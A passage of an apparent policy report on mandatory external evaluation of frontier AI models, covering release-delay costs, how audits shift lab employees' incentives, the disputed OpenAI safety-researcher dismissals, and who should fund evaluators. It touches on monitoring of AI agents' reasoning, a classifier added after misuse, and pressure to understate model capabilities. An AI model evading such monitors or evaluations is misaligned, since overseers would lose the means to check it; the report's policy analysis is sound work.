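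Anthropic then added a classifier to block such attempts (Kanchwala, 2026, *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*) and began restoring access on 1 July. According to Gokkoyun (2026) in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with the company for two weeks to "analyze and approve" the model. The 19 days correspond to F + R in the formula, so the assumed four weeks seem reasonable, or even slightly long for a narrow fault.

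Neither delay came from a law on evaluation. The Fable 5 order was an export control. According to Quartz (2026), the GPT-5.6 restrictions went beyond the voluntary framework because the government decided who could have access. OpenAI complied but asked for a "repeatable process for future model releases". If officials will intervene anyway, a mandate with a published standard could reduce delay, especially if it also set a deadline for the government, as the American AI Security Act would.

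### Is delay a cost or a benefit?

Opponents of pre-release review argue that it deprives people of useful technology and helps foreign rivals. OpenAI complained that the GPT-5.6 process kept its best tools from users, businesses and people who defend computer systems. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, warned the president that the June order would slow innovation and hurt the United States in its race with China. The complaint about defenders is reasonable, since they could have used the model to find and repair flaws, but earlier release would also have given attackers more time with it.

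How much of its lead a country loses depends on whether a mandate delays training or public release. Amodei estimates that leading American companies are often only a few months apart and that Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones. If a mandate delayed the training of each new model by five weeks, a company that trained two generations a year would fall ten weeks further behind schedule every year. A rival without the delay could close a six-month gap in about two and a half years. A five-week delay to public release would not accumulate in the same way, because the company could start building the next model in the meantime.

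If the mandate covers only public release, delays do less harm to competitiveness, but they also offer less protection. A dangerous model could still cause damage inside the company, or help to build a more dangerous successor, while the public version waited for approval. Extending the mandate to training and internal use would address those risks but harm competitiveness much more.

Amodei sees slower development as part of the purpose. He considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, but KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* quotes him as wanting the industry to "slow down enough to navigate it safely". On this view, a few extra weeks are worth the $67 million a week if companies use them to secure their models. Anthropic has accepted delays that Amodei calls costly, which makes his position more credible. But it is also one of the market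 leaders and could benefit from rules that slow its competitors.

Evaluation is a crude way to control the pace of AI development. The delay would depend partly on how many evaluators were available, so a shortage would hold up safe models as well as dangerous ones. Amodei's proposal lists pace controls separately from testing and audits, which seems right. A government that wants slower development can set the pace directly and hire enough evaluators to keep the queue short.

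A mandate could instead impose a delay only when a test finds dangerous capabilities. *Coordinated Pausing* describes four versions of such a scheme. In one, a single auditor tests several developers' models, and all of those developers pause if any model fails. In another, the law requires developers to run evaluations, pause if they discover dangerous capabilities, and resume only after meeting safety thresholds. Pausing together would keep the company that failed from losing customers to the others, but one company's failed test would delay all of them, and foreign developers outside the scheme could continue.

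Some supporters of testing expect it to save time overall by preventing longer interruptions later. It would do so if:

reduction in the chance of a later pause × length of that pause > delay from testing

Counting only the developer's time, a two-week testing delay would be worthwhile if the testing made a six-month shutdown at least 8 percentage points less likely. For a 19-day interruption like Fable 5's, testing would have to reduce the chance by 74 points, which is implausible. A test that prevented an attack on someone else's systems could be worth the delay even if it saved the developer no time.

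Testing might also increase sales. Hatheway argues that people need to trust AI before they adopt it widely, and cites a global survey in which 54% of respondents were wary of it. On the assumptions used here, if outside evaluation raised the model's annual sales by about 4%, the gain would offset the cost of the two-week delay. However, the survey does not show that an evaluator's report would make people less wary.

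Extensive testing before launch did not prevent the later pause of Fable 5, which weakens the claim that testing prevents such pauses. Anthropic said the flaws found in the government's demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. It argued that recalling models over such a narrow weakness would "essentially halt all new model deployments", as quoted in Market Realist's *Why Was ‘Fable 5’ Banned?* (2026). The company and the government had not agreed on what counted as passing, so even a good result gave Anthropic little protection once officials changed their minds.

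## How does it change the incentives of people who work at the labs?

External evaluation shows employees' work to outsiders who can embarrass their employer. That could change what employees work on, what they write down, how much influence safety staff have and whom they are willing to talk to. No mandate has been in force long enough to measure these effects. The evidence consists of an economic model, accounts from current and former employees, and one disputed set of dismissals.

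### What developers reward

Outsiders know little about how frontier developers decide bonuses and promotions. Staff can gain from successful releases, well-known publications, more valuable shares and their colleagues' respect. Safety work can bring publications and respect, but it competes with releases for resources. Jan Leike, who co-led the OpenAI team working on how to control future AI systems, resigned in May 2024. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) quotes his complaint that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI's leaders replied that they were willing to delay a release if a model had not met their safety standard.

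Employees who own shares have a direct financial stake in what evaluators publish. Someone with $2 million in shares would lose $20,000 if a critical report cut the company's value by 1%, but would avoid losing $200,000 if the evaluation prevented a scandal that would have cut it by 10%. These employees therefore have reason to want problems found but not publicized. However, one employee can rarely affect the share price, so the opinions of managers and colleagues probably influence daily behavior more.

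### Effort moves to what evaluators test

If managers reward good test results, staff may neglect work that no evaluator tests. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives a general model of this problem. One of its examples is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill basic skills and stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, which standardised tests don't measure.

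A simple version of the model shows how the shift happens. Suppose a safety researcher divides their effort between tested work, *t*, such as making a model refuse requests about biological weapons, and untested work, *u*, such as looking for new kinds of failure. They choose the amounts that maximise:

b₁t + b₂u − (t + u)²/2

Here b₁ and b₂ are the rewards for each unit of tested and untested effort. The last term is the burden of working on the researcher, which depends only on total effort. Each extra unit of effort adds *t* + *u* to that burden, so the researcher keeps working until *t* + *u* equals the reward.

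If both rewards are 2, total effort is 2 and any split is equally good for the researcher. If the company raises the reward for tested work to 3, total effort rises to 3 and all of it goes to tested work. The researcher would need a reward of 3 to do another unit of work, and untested work brings only 2. The company would see a harder-working employee and better test results, while nobody looked for new kinds of failure. Even a reward of 2.01 for tested work would end the untested work.

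This result depends on the assumption that the two kinds of work compete completely for the researcher's attention. A more flexible cost function is (t² + u²)/2 + c·t·u, where *c* measures how much the two kinds of work compete. Setting *c* to 1 gives the original model, and a negative *c* means each kind of work makes the other easier.

| Relationship between the tasks | c | Untested effort when both rewards are 2 | Untested effort when the tested reward is 3 |
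|---|---|---|---|
| Compete completely | 1 | Anything from 0 to 2 | 0 |
| Compete partly | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Independent | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Help each other | −0.5 | 4 | 4.7 |

Some safety work belongs in the last row. For example, software that records what AI agents do can satisfy an evaluator and also help a researcher find problems nobody had thought to test for.

The result also doesn't hold if staff care enough about the untested work. If the researcher gets personal satisfaction worth 1.5 from each unit of untested work, the total reward for that work is 3.5, and they will keep doing it even after the reward for tested work rises to 3. Many people join safety teams because they worry about the risks, so this exception could be important, though it protects only the work that employees care about.

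Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a fixed wage can be better than performance pay when important parts of a job are hard to measure. A developer could therefore avoid tying safety researchers' bonuses to evaluation results. Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend putting easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. One team could prepare for evaluations while another did open-ended research, although evaluators would still need to question the researchers who know the model best.

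Evaluators can help by being less predictable. Suppose the extra reward of 1 goes to whichever kind of work the evaluator decides to examine, and the researcher thinks both kinds are equally likely to be chosen. Each then has an expected reward of 2.5, so the researcher has no reason to abandon either. An embedded evaluator who sets their own priorities is harder to predict than an auditor with a published checklist.

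The nearest thing to evidence from a frontier developer concerns Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for managing catastrophic risk. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that until February 2026 the policy set out which safeguards Anthropic needed at each level of model capability. Holden Karnofsky, the Anthropic employee who led the rewrite, believes the old policy made the company's models harder to misuse. This took work from many teams with other priorities, and a public target helped get their cooperation.

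Karnofsky was less sure about security. The policy led Anthropic to hire more security staff, but also to concentrate on a few measures, such as limiting how quickly data could leave its network. He worried that the company had put too little effort into many small, unglamorous improvements. His account fits the model fairly well, since total effort rose and much of it went to the named targets. But it is one person's judgement of a policy the company wrote for itself, and an outside evaluator might have chosen better or worse targets.

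### Staff write less down

Evaluators rely heavily on written records, which gives employees a reason to be careful about what they write. A researcher who types "I'm not sure this monitor works" into a shared document may find the sentence in an evaluator's report a year later, so it is safer to say it in a meeting. Staff could also bring lawyers into sensitive discussions, because even METR's broad access at Anthropic excludes legally privileged material. Copying a lawyer into an ordinary technical discussion doesn't make it privileged, but it might delay an evaluator's request.

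A company can look safer while becoming less safe if its staff stop recording some of their concerns for fear of an audit. Suppose a team would otherwise write down 100 concerns a year, five of them serious. If staff leave out 20 of the 100 at random, an evaluator will see only 80, and on average one serious concern will go unrecorded. An evaluator who treated the lower count as a good sign would reward the team for hiding concerns.

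This argument is mostly theoretical, since nobody has shown publicly that employees of a frontier developer write less down because an evaluator might read it. According to CNBC, Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026, said that former colleagues were afraid the company would search their personal phones for messages to the three or to outside organisations. His account is second-hand, and those colleagues feared their employer rather than an evaluator, but it suggests how quickly people can become nervous about written messages.

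There are also good reasons to keep writing things down. Large research teams can't work without records, and AI agents generate logs automatically. When Anthropic wrote a public report on its safeguards in 2025, Karnofsky found that gathering the information in one place helped the company see its own weaknesses. Staff can therefore write more but less candidly, producing long, polished reports while keeping their early doubts to themselves. An evaluator who compares the reports with raw logs and private interviews is more likely to notice this than one who reads only the reports.

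### When an honest answer is expensive

Staff may also skew their conclusions, especially if one answer would be very costly for the company. Anthropic's old policy committed it to pause development and deployment if a model reached a new capability level without the required safeguards. Williams and Freund report that this gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had reached the next level, and that this incentive was one of Anthropic's reasons for rewriting the policy.

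Delaying a new model costs about $67 million a week on the assumptions in the previous section, so a six-month pause would cost about $1.7 billion. Few researchers would want to trigger such a pause with a borderline judgement. Karnofsky wrote that he had felt great pressure to conclude that Anthropic's models lacked the relevant capabilities, or that its safeguards would be strong enough in time, but he didn't think the company had made unreasonable decisions.

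His account deserves weight because he described a weakness in his own employer's process. But he was also defending a change that freed Anthropic from a potentially expensive commitment, so the company had an interest in showing that the commitment did harm. No one has published a comparison of Anthropic's risk judgements before and after the rewrite that could settle the question.

Under its new policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months but no longer implies that it will pause if the risk is too high. Williams and Freund came to view this fairly favourably, since they doubted that Anthropic would have paused anyway. They still worry that the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a dangerous model, because a report that admitted an unacceptable risk would attract less scrutiny than a broken promise to pause. They also point out that Anthropic mostly judges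 its own progress.

A mandate would face the same trade-off. If a bad result automatically blocks a release, employees have a strong reason to avoid producing one, but if it has no consequences, they can be honest and managers can ignore them. A regulator could reduce the pressure on employees by responding in steps, for instance by requiring closer monitoring or limiting access before blocking a release.

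Giving the final judgement to an outsider would also take some pressure off staff, who would no longer have to announce that their own company's model was too dangerous. Some pressure would remain, because the evaluator would still depend on those employees for evidence. An employee who would have argued for a lower risk rating might instead leave out an inconvenient test result.

### Safety staff gain leverage

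External evaluation can help safety staff in arguments with their managers. A researcher who wants to delay a launch to repair a monitoring system may lose if their only argument is that the repair is prudent. The argument that METR will ask why the lab didn't make the repair is harder to dismiss, particularly if METR can publish the answer.

Suppose the repair would cost $400,000 and otherwise bring the company no financial benefit, while having to admit the fault publicly would cost it $3 million in lost business. A manager who cares only about money should approve the repair when the chance of an evaluator finding the fault exceeds 13%. Evaluators can therefore change decisions without checking everything, as long as they check often enough for managers to take the possibility seriously.

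Anthropic's public reports seem to have had an effect like this. Karnofsky recalled that when staff considered changing the filters that block dangerous requests, or exempting a customer from them, people often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next report. The reports made staff justify changes but didn't prevent them. METR's question about chain-of-thought pressure, which led Anthropic to correct its report, is another example. Both are anecdotes, and neither involved a legal mandate.

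An evaluator might also have helped Leike's team. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by 2023, spread over four years. But The Hindu's *How the cracks in OpenAI’s foundation reignited mistrust in Sam Altman* cites a report that the company never specified how or when it would provide this. An evaluator checking the company against its promises would have asked how much the team had received, and managers would have had to answer, though this might not have gotten the team any more computing power.

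However, managers can avoid awkward questions by promising less. If an auditor checks whether a company follows its own framework, each precise commitment is another way to fail, so lawyers may prefer vague wording and safety staff may lose targets they could have cited. Minimum requirements set by a regulator, like those the FRONTIER Act would create, would limit how much companies could weaken their commitments.

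Leverage could also make safety staff less popular. An employee who suggests questions for an evaluator to ask may be exposing a real danger or trying to win an internal argument, and managers will not always know which. Managers who start to see safety researchers as the evaluator's allies may stop inviting them to important meetings. There is no public evidence on how often this happens, but the dismissals at OpenAI show how badly trust can break down.

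### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. They were Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. According to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*, people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that OpenAI accused the researchers of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

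Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research during their investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He said the company told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "[T]alking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post reproduced in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his repeated warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor how its agents reason.

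Balesni had also worked on the Hugging Face investigation. He said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. In their open letter, the researchers also say he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

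Wang's case appeared different. She said OpenAI had fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed access to the inbox for work and couldn't get the IT department to remove that access. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that, according to the letter, she told an executive after accidentally opening a sensitive email.

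OpenAI said an investigation had found that all three researchers had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the company's 9 October statement, which describes a breach that went beyond what the letter discussed. OpenAI denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns and said many of its researchers worked productively with outside safety organisations. It also told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem was not limited to their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). METR declined to comment.

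Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, citing their handling of information, and that Korbak's job included working with METR. They disagree about whether the three broke the rules and whether that was the real reason for the dismissals. The researchers said they had followed the working norms of the time and coordinated their outside contacts with executives and board members. OpenAI did not say publicly what information they had allegedly mishandled, so outsiders can't judge who is right.

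The dismissals could discourage other staff from talking to METR even if OpenAI was right. Employees who know that a colleague talked to METR, but not exactly which rule the colleague broke, may not know how to avoid breaking it and may decide not to talk to METR at all. The three wrote that their former colleagues were now unsure where they stood. OpenAI's promise to be "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes might reassure some of them, but a clear list of what staff may share would probably help more.

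OpenAI made METR one of its four assessors in November, although the researchers Balesni and Korbak had worried that the company would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR.

### Who dares to speak to an assessor?

An employee who tells an assessor about a problem takes a risk, while most of the benefit goes to other people. If speaking openly carried a 2% chance of losing their job and $1 million in unvested shares, the expected cost would be $20,000, not counting lost salary or damage to their career. Some would speak anyway, but others would leave it to someone else.

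An evaluation can become much less likely to find a problem even if only some of the employees who know about it stay silent. Suppose four of the 40 researchers on a team know that a safeguard has failed, and an assessor interviews five members of the team at random. The assessor has a 43% chance of interviewing at least one who knows. If two of the four are too nervous to mention the failure, the chance of hearing about it falls to 24%, and it could be zero if the company chooses the five interviewees.

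Employees had reasons to be cautious before embedded evaluators arrived. In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. The next month, Vox reported that departing employees could keep shares they had already earned only if they agreed never to criticise the company. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI gets defensive after losing top safety researchers* quotes Altman as saying that he hadn't known about the provision on cancelling shares and that it "should never have been" in any documents.

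Current and former employees responded with a public letter asking AI companies to drop such agreements, create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, and not retaliate against staff who speak publicly. Techopedia's *OpenAI Defends its Safeguards and Safety Record* reports that four current OpenAI employees signed the letter. Most of the current and former OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously, which suggests they took the risk of retaliation seriously.

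Lab employees who raise safety concerns now have some protections. Anthropic gives staff an anonymous channel for reporting violations of its safety policy, and an outside party checks every year whether the company follows the policy's main procedures. California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain safety staff who report catastrophic dangers to the attorney general, federal authorities, or managers and colleagues with the power to act. The law doesn't list private evaluators, so an employee who takes the same concern to METR may have less protection than one who takes it to the state.

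Private interviews, which METR has asked developers to allow, would help protect employees because managers wouldn't hear who said what. They offer less protection on a small team, where a detail in a report may identify the only person who knew it. Under OpenAI's attestation rule, asking the company to confirm an employee's statement could also reveal what the employee said.

Developers have a fair objection to protecting everything an employee tells an evaluator. A researcher could pass on training methods that have nothing to do with safety, and the evaluator might work with a competitor next year. A law could instead protect only relevant disclosures to an approved assessor who is bound by a confidentiality agreement. It could also require the company to give written reasons if it dismisses someone who recently worked with an assessor, and let an independent body review them. A developer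 could still dismiss an employee for a real leak, but it would have to show that body the evidence.

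## Who pays, and is the burden heavier for smaller developers?

Most of the mandates proposed in the United States would make each developer pay for its own evaluation. Donors, taxpayers, insurers or a fund shared by several developers could pay instead, and the choice affects how much anyone can trust the result. No AI mandate has been in force long enough to compare these options, so the evidence comes from voluntary contracts, an experiment with pollution auditors in India, and American audit rules for public companies.

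| Source of money | Who pays first | Who picks the evaluator | Main threat to independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer hires its assessor | The developer | The developer | The assessor wants to keep the client |
| Donations | Donors | Evaluator and developer, by agreement | Donors' interests, and reliance on the developer for access |
| Common fund | All contributing developers | The fund | Contributors may influence the fund |
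| Government | Taxpayers, or developers through fees | The government | Political pressure |
| Insurance | The developer, through premiums | The insurer | The insurer ignores losses it doesn't cover |

Whoever first pays for an evaluation may pass the cost on. If a law raises costs for every developer, they can all raise prices, and customers bear part of the cost. A developer whose rivals are not covered by the law would lose customers if it raised prices, so its shareholders would bear more of the cost.

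### When the developer hires its assessor

The FRONTIER Act and the New York bill use the auditee-pays model, in which the developer hires and pays its assessor. The FRONTIER Act bans payments tied to the result, but an assessor can still lose the client. Suppose an assessor expects $10 million in profit from a developer over the next five years, and an honest but harsh report would raise the chance of losing that business by 20 percentage points. That report would cost the assessor $2 million on average. If the assessor also expected $50 million in profit from consulting for the same developer, the cost would rise to $12 million.

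Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, give the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts. Arthur Andersen overlooked signs of fraud, and Enron collapsed. Assessors can also become more lenient if they own shares in the audited company, receive bonuses linked to its performance or hope to work there.

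Anthropic's contract with Accenture raises similar concerns. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announces that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Their combined investment would average at least $400 million a year, about 29 times the contributions METR received in 2024. This money is for building capacity, so it isn't the price of evaluating Anthropic's models.

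Anthropic pays for Accenture's work directly, citing the urgency of the task. But it says that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports that Accenture can also work for other developers and Anthropic can bring in other evaluators.

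Accenture has other business with Anthropic, including helping to promote its tools to companies. NPR found that the two companies' press releases did not address the potential conflict of interest. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), so a report that Claude was unsafe could embarrass both companies. No one has shown that Accenture has softened a finding, and a large consulting firm may depend less on one client than a small evaluator would. But on the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers signed a public letter saying that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with frontier companies, a standard Accenture would probably not meet.

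### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on the auditee-pays model comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment on 473 plants, run with the state's environmental regulator. About half the plants, chosen at random, moved to an alternative system, while the rest continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

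Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a flat fee from a central pool. Other technicians then back-checked the auditors' work by repeating a random sample of the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine particles in smoke), while independent measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. Auditors who worked under both systems were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from hiring more honest people. The plants also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much emissions varied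 between plants).

These results support the case for taking the choice of evaluator away from developers, as California's expert report suggests the state might do. But the experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much random assignment would achieve without central payment or back-checks. Pollution is also easier to check than AI risk. A second technician can measure the same chimney's emissions a few days later and compare them with the same legal limit, while two competent AI evaluators may disagree about what a test result means.

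Back-checks would be most useful for the parts of an AI evaluation that another team can repeat, such as scoring transcripts or rerunning a test. Back-checking a fifth of the work in a $1.0 million evaluation would add roughly $200,000 to the cost. The developer would also have to give a second team access to confidential material.

### Evaluators that live on donations

METR takes no payment from AI companies or their executives, and says it took none from OpenAI for its 2026 report on the Hugging Face attack. Donors therefore pay for its staff, while developers still provide their own employees' time and some computing. METR does not risk losing a paying client, but developers could still withdraw its access. In a disclosure that NPR quotes, METR acknowledged that its work with non-public models and its free use of companies' products "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies".

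METR also has personal ties to AI companies. It works from a shared research centre, Constellation, that hosts some AI company staff, and some people on the project covered by the disclosure had close relationships with AI company employees. David Sacks has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to The Straits Times. METR has since adopted a conflict-of-interest policy, but a strict ban on personal ties would be hard to apply. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with enough expertise will probably have come into contact with AI companies during their careers.

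Donations are also a poor way to fund evaluations that the law requires. Donors can stop giving or choose which risks to fund, and a developer can't comply with a mandate if its evaluator runs out of money. Koivula and Tlaie call philanthropic support unpredictable and insufficient. METR, a well-known evaluator, has secured $71 million in commitments, but smaller evaluators may not be able to raise as much. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Brown University computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian says evaluators need "a viable business model".

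### A common fund

Koivula and Tlaie want frontier developers to pay into an AI Assessment Fund that would choose and pay assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They put top companies' capital spending at $19 billion to $100 billion, so each would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million. That is similar to the average audit fee of an S&P 500 company, and would cover the labour cost of 10 to 50 projects like Apollo's at OpenAI.

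The Frontier Model Forum, which represents the developers, would bring together the first contributors, but an independent nonprofit would run the fund. The nonprofit would set minimum qualifications for assessors, approve their methods and rotate them between companies after a set period. Assessors would also have a protected channel for reporting interference. Under this plan, a developer couldn't punish a critical assessor by hiring a different one.

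If developers paid for evaluations through a voluntary fund, a developer could still stop contributing. A law could make contributions compulsory, which would also prevent some developers from relying on others to pay. The fund would also need protection from its largest contributors, who might press for less demanding tests across the board even if they didn't try to influence any particular report.

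Capital spending is a poor basis for the levy. A developer that rents computing power has little capital spending, so it would owe little even if it trained very dangerous models, while a cloud company that built data centres could owe a great deal. A levy on all AI development spending, the measure the FRONTIER Act uses for its thresholds, would fall more directly on the activity that creates the need for evaluation.

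### Government and insurance

If the government pays, taxpayers bear the cost unless it charges developers a fee. The Great American AI Act, the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, would have authorised $100 million a year through fiscal year 2029 for CAISI, the federal evaluation centre. That annual sum is more than seven times the contributions METR received in 2024. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, still wants Congress to invest heavily in the centre.

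Public funding makes an evaluator independent of developers, but not of politicians. CAISI, for example, stopped publishing its assessments in June 2026 after officials told it to. A fixed budget can also leave a government evaluator short of staff when several companies release models in the same month.

Insurers could make evaluation a condition of cover or charge evaluated developers less. There is a precedent in Germany, where a boiler explosion at a brewery in 1865 led more than 20 entrepreneurs to found an association that inspected and insured steam boilers. The association became the first of the TÜV safety inspection organisations. An insurer benefits from accurate inspections because it pays for accidents caused by faults that a careless inspector misses.

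Suppose a developer buys $500 million of insurance and has a 2% chance each year of a claim for the full amount. The insurer expects to pay $10 million a year. If an evaluation leads to repairs that reduce the chance to 1.5%, expected claims fall by $2.5 million a year, enough to justify a $1 million evaluation. But if the worst accident would cause $100 billion in damage, the insurer's loss is still limited to $500 million, so it has no financial reason to pay for tests that would prevent the other $99.5 billion.

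Koivula and Tlaie acknowledge that AI risks may be too widespread for ordinary insurance, since one faulty model could harm many customers at once. They argue that insurance would work only alongside laws that make developers liable for the harm they cause. A Fortune article (2026) argued that the FRONTIER Act would eventually draw insurers into the evaluation market, but the act's sponsors could not rely on insurers being there when the first audits fell due.

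### Why fixed costs weigh more on small companies

Some of the work in an audit is the same whatever the company's size. Every developer needs a lawyer to review the contract, a secure way to share documents and someone to answer questions. If one company spends half as much on AI each year as another, this fixed cost takes up twice the share of its AI spending.

The table assumes that an annual audit costs every developer $3 million. The second and third rows use the FRONTIER Act's spending thresholds for large and very large developers, divided by three because they cover 36 months.

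| Annual AI spending | Audit cost as a share of spending |
|---|---|
| $20 million | 15% |
| $333 million | 0.9% |
| $3.3 billion | 0.09% |
| $30 billion | 0.01% |

The Future Society also estimated that compliance takes a much larger share of the investment in smaller models. Thresholds exempt companies like the one in the first row, but the burden remains unequal among the rest. A developer just above the first threshold would pay 90 times as large a share as one spending $30 billion. That share is still fairly small, at 0.9%, and the true gap would be narrower because larger companies have more models and records to examine.

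### What Sarbanes-Oxley cost

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 provides more than 20 years of evidence on compulsory audits. Section 404(b) requires larger public companies to pay an outside auditor to examine their internal controls, the procedures that keep their accounts accurate. In the House Committee on Financial Services' *Reassessing Sarbanes-Oxley* (2025), the record of a June hearing, Lawrence Cunningham of the University of Delaware put the Act's average cost at $1.5 million per company a year, with a quarter of companies paying over $2 million.

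Arcutis, a drug company with 350 employees, revenue below $200 million and no profits yet, paid $2.2 million in audit fees in 2024. Frank Watanabe, who runs the company, said that Section 404(b) had roughly doubled its fees, so about $1.1 million was due to the rule. Outside compliance help cost another $500,000, bringing the total to $1.6 million, or at least 0.8% of revenue. The same bill would be less than 0.003% of revenue for the $60 billion company with which Watanabe compared his own.

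Watanabe was asking Congress to exempt more companies, and he is vice chair of a trade group for biotech firms. The $11 million that Arcutis has spent on Section 404(b) is also only about 0.8% of the $1.4 billion it has invested in developing its products.

*The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Iliev, 2010) provides stronger evidence than one executive's account because it compares similar firms on either side of a regulatory cutoff. Companies with less than $75 million of publicly traded shares had more time to comply. Compliance raised audit fees and led companies to report their earnings more cautiously. On balance, it reduced the market value of small firms, which suggests their investors thought the costs exceeded the benefits.

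Audit costs haven't steadily fallen with practice. John Coates of Harvard Law School told the committee that the regulator of auditors had eased the requirements in 2007. But Ann Wagner, who chaired the hearing, cited recent surveys showing that costs were rising, and Arcutis's audit fees rose by 24% in one year. Coates argued that regulators should adjust the rules for young companies because a statute would quickly become outdated. The FRONTIER Act would similarly let an official set and revise its minimum requirements.

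The indirect costs may be larger. Abigail Allen of Brigham Young University and two colleagues studied young firms that invested heavily in research and weren't yet generating cash. These firms' research spending relative to their size fell by 9% to 12% after Sarbanes-Oxley, and their patent filings fell by 6%. Allen attributed the declines to compliance taking money and time from research, and to centralised controls discouraging risky projects. She found no improvement in these firms' financial reporting, although mature firms' reporting did improve. Coates praised the study but emphasised that most companies covered by Section 404(b) had benefited.

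### Staying below the line

A size threshold protects small companies but also gives them a reason to stay small. Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024), in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, found unusually many firms just below the size limits at which American disclosure and governance rules begin to apply. They used this bunching to estimate how much firms would give up to avoid the rules, and put the total cost of compliance for the median public company at 4.1% of its market value. This figure covers many rules, so it doesn't measure the cost of an audit alone.

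Cunningham told the hearing that Sarbanes-Oxley had contributed to a fall in the number of American public companies from about 6,500 to 4,000. Ewens, Xiao and Xu found that higher regulatory costs explained only a small part of the decline, which suggests that the law's contribution was limited.

Thresholds can cause problems for growing firms even when the firms aren't trying to stay below them. Arcutis became subject to Section 404(b) in 2021, when its market value exceeded $700 million, and stopped being subject to it two years later, when the value of its publicly traded shares fell below that level. It kept its compliance systems because it expected to qualify again, which it did in 2024. Watanabe suggested averaging a company's size over a longer period. The FRONTIER Act already does something similar by measuring spending over 36 months, so one expensive training run is less likely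 to move a developer in and out of the audit requirement.

Developers could still try to stay below the threshold. If exceeding it by $1 million triggered a $3 million annual audit, a company might postpone a purchase or train a slightly smaller model. King identifies a larger gap in the definition of a very large developer, which requires exceeding both the revenue and the spending thresholds. A research company with no sales could spend well over $10 billion without needing an IVO. He recommends that exceeding either threshold should be enough.

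King's change would catch dangerous models that have no customers yet, but would also add costs before a company had income to cover them. For a company able to raise more than $10 billion, this seems a reasonable trade-off. He also criticises the computing threshold because the government could raise it but not lower it. If developers learned to build equally capable models with less computing, some of those models would fall outside the law without being any safer.

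### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Sarbanes-Oxley mainly protects investors, while AI evaluation is meant to protect everyone a model could harm. Iliev's study is therefore less applicable to AI evaluation, because a developer's share price would not reflect most of the benefit of preventing an attack on somebody else. Allen thinks young firms gained little from the audits partly because a few owners already watched their managers closely. Close supervision by a frontier developer's owners would not protect the public if those owners also wanted a fast release.

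The companies also differ in size. Arcutis has revenue below $200 million, while the FRONTIER Act would require audits only of developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years. A $1.5 million audit would hardly affect these developers' research budgets, but a delayed release or a leaked secret could cost them far more.

A public company can avoid Section 404(b) by going private, but a frontier developer could avoid an AI mandate only by staying below the thresholds or moving its work outside the law's jurisdiction. AI evaluators also have to spread their costs over a handful of potential clients and keep changing their methods, whereas financial auditing is an established profession with thousands of clients.

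### Too few evaluators

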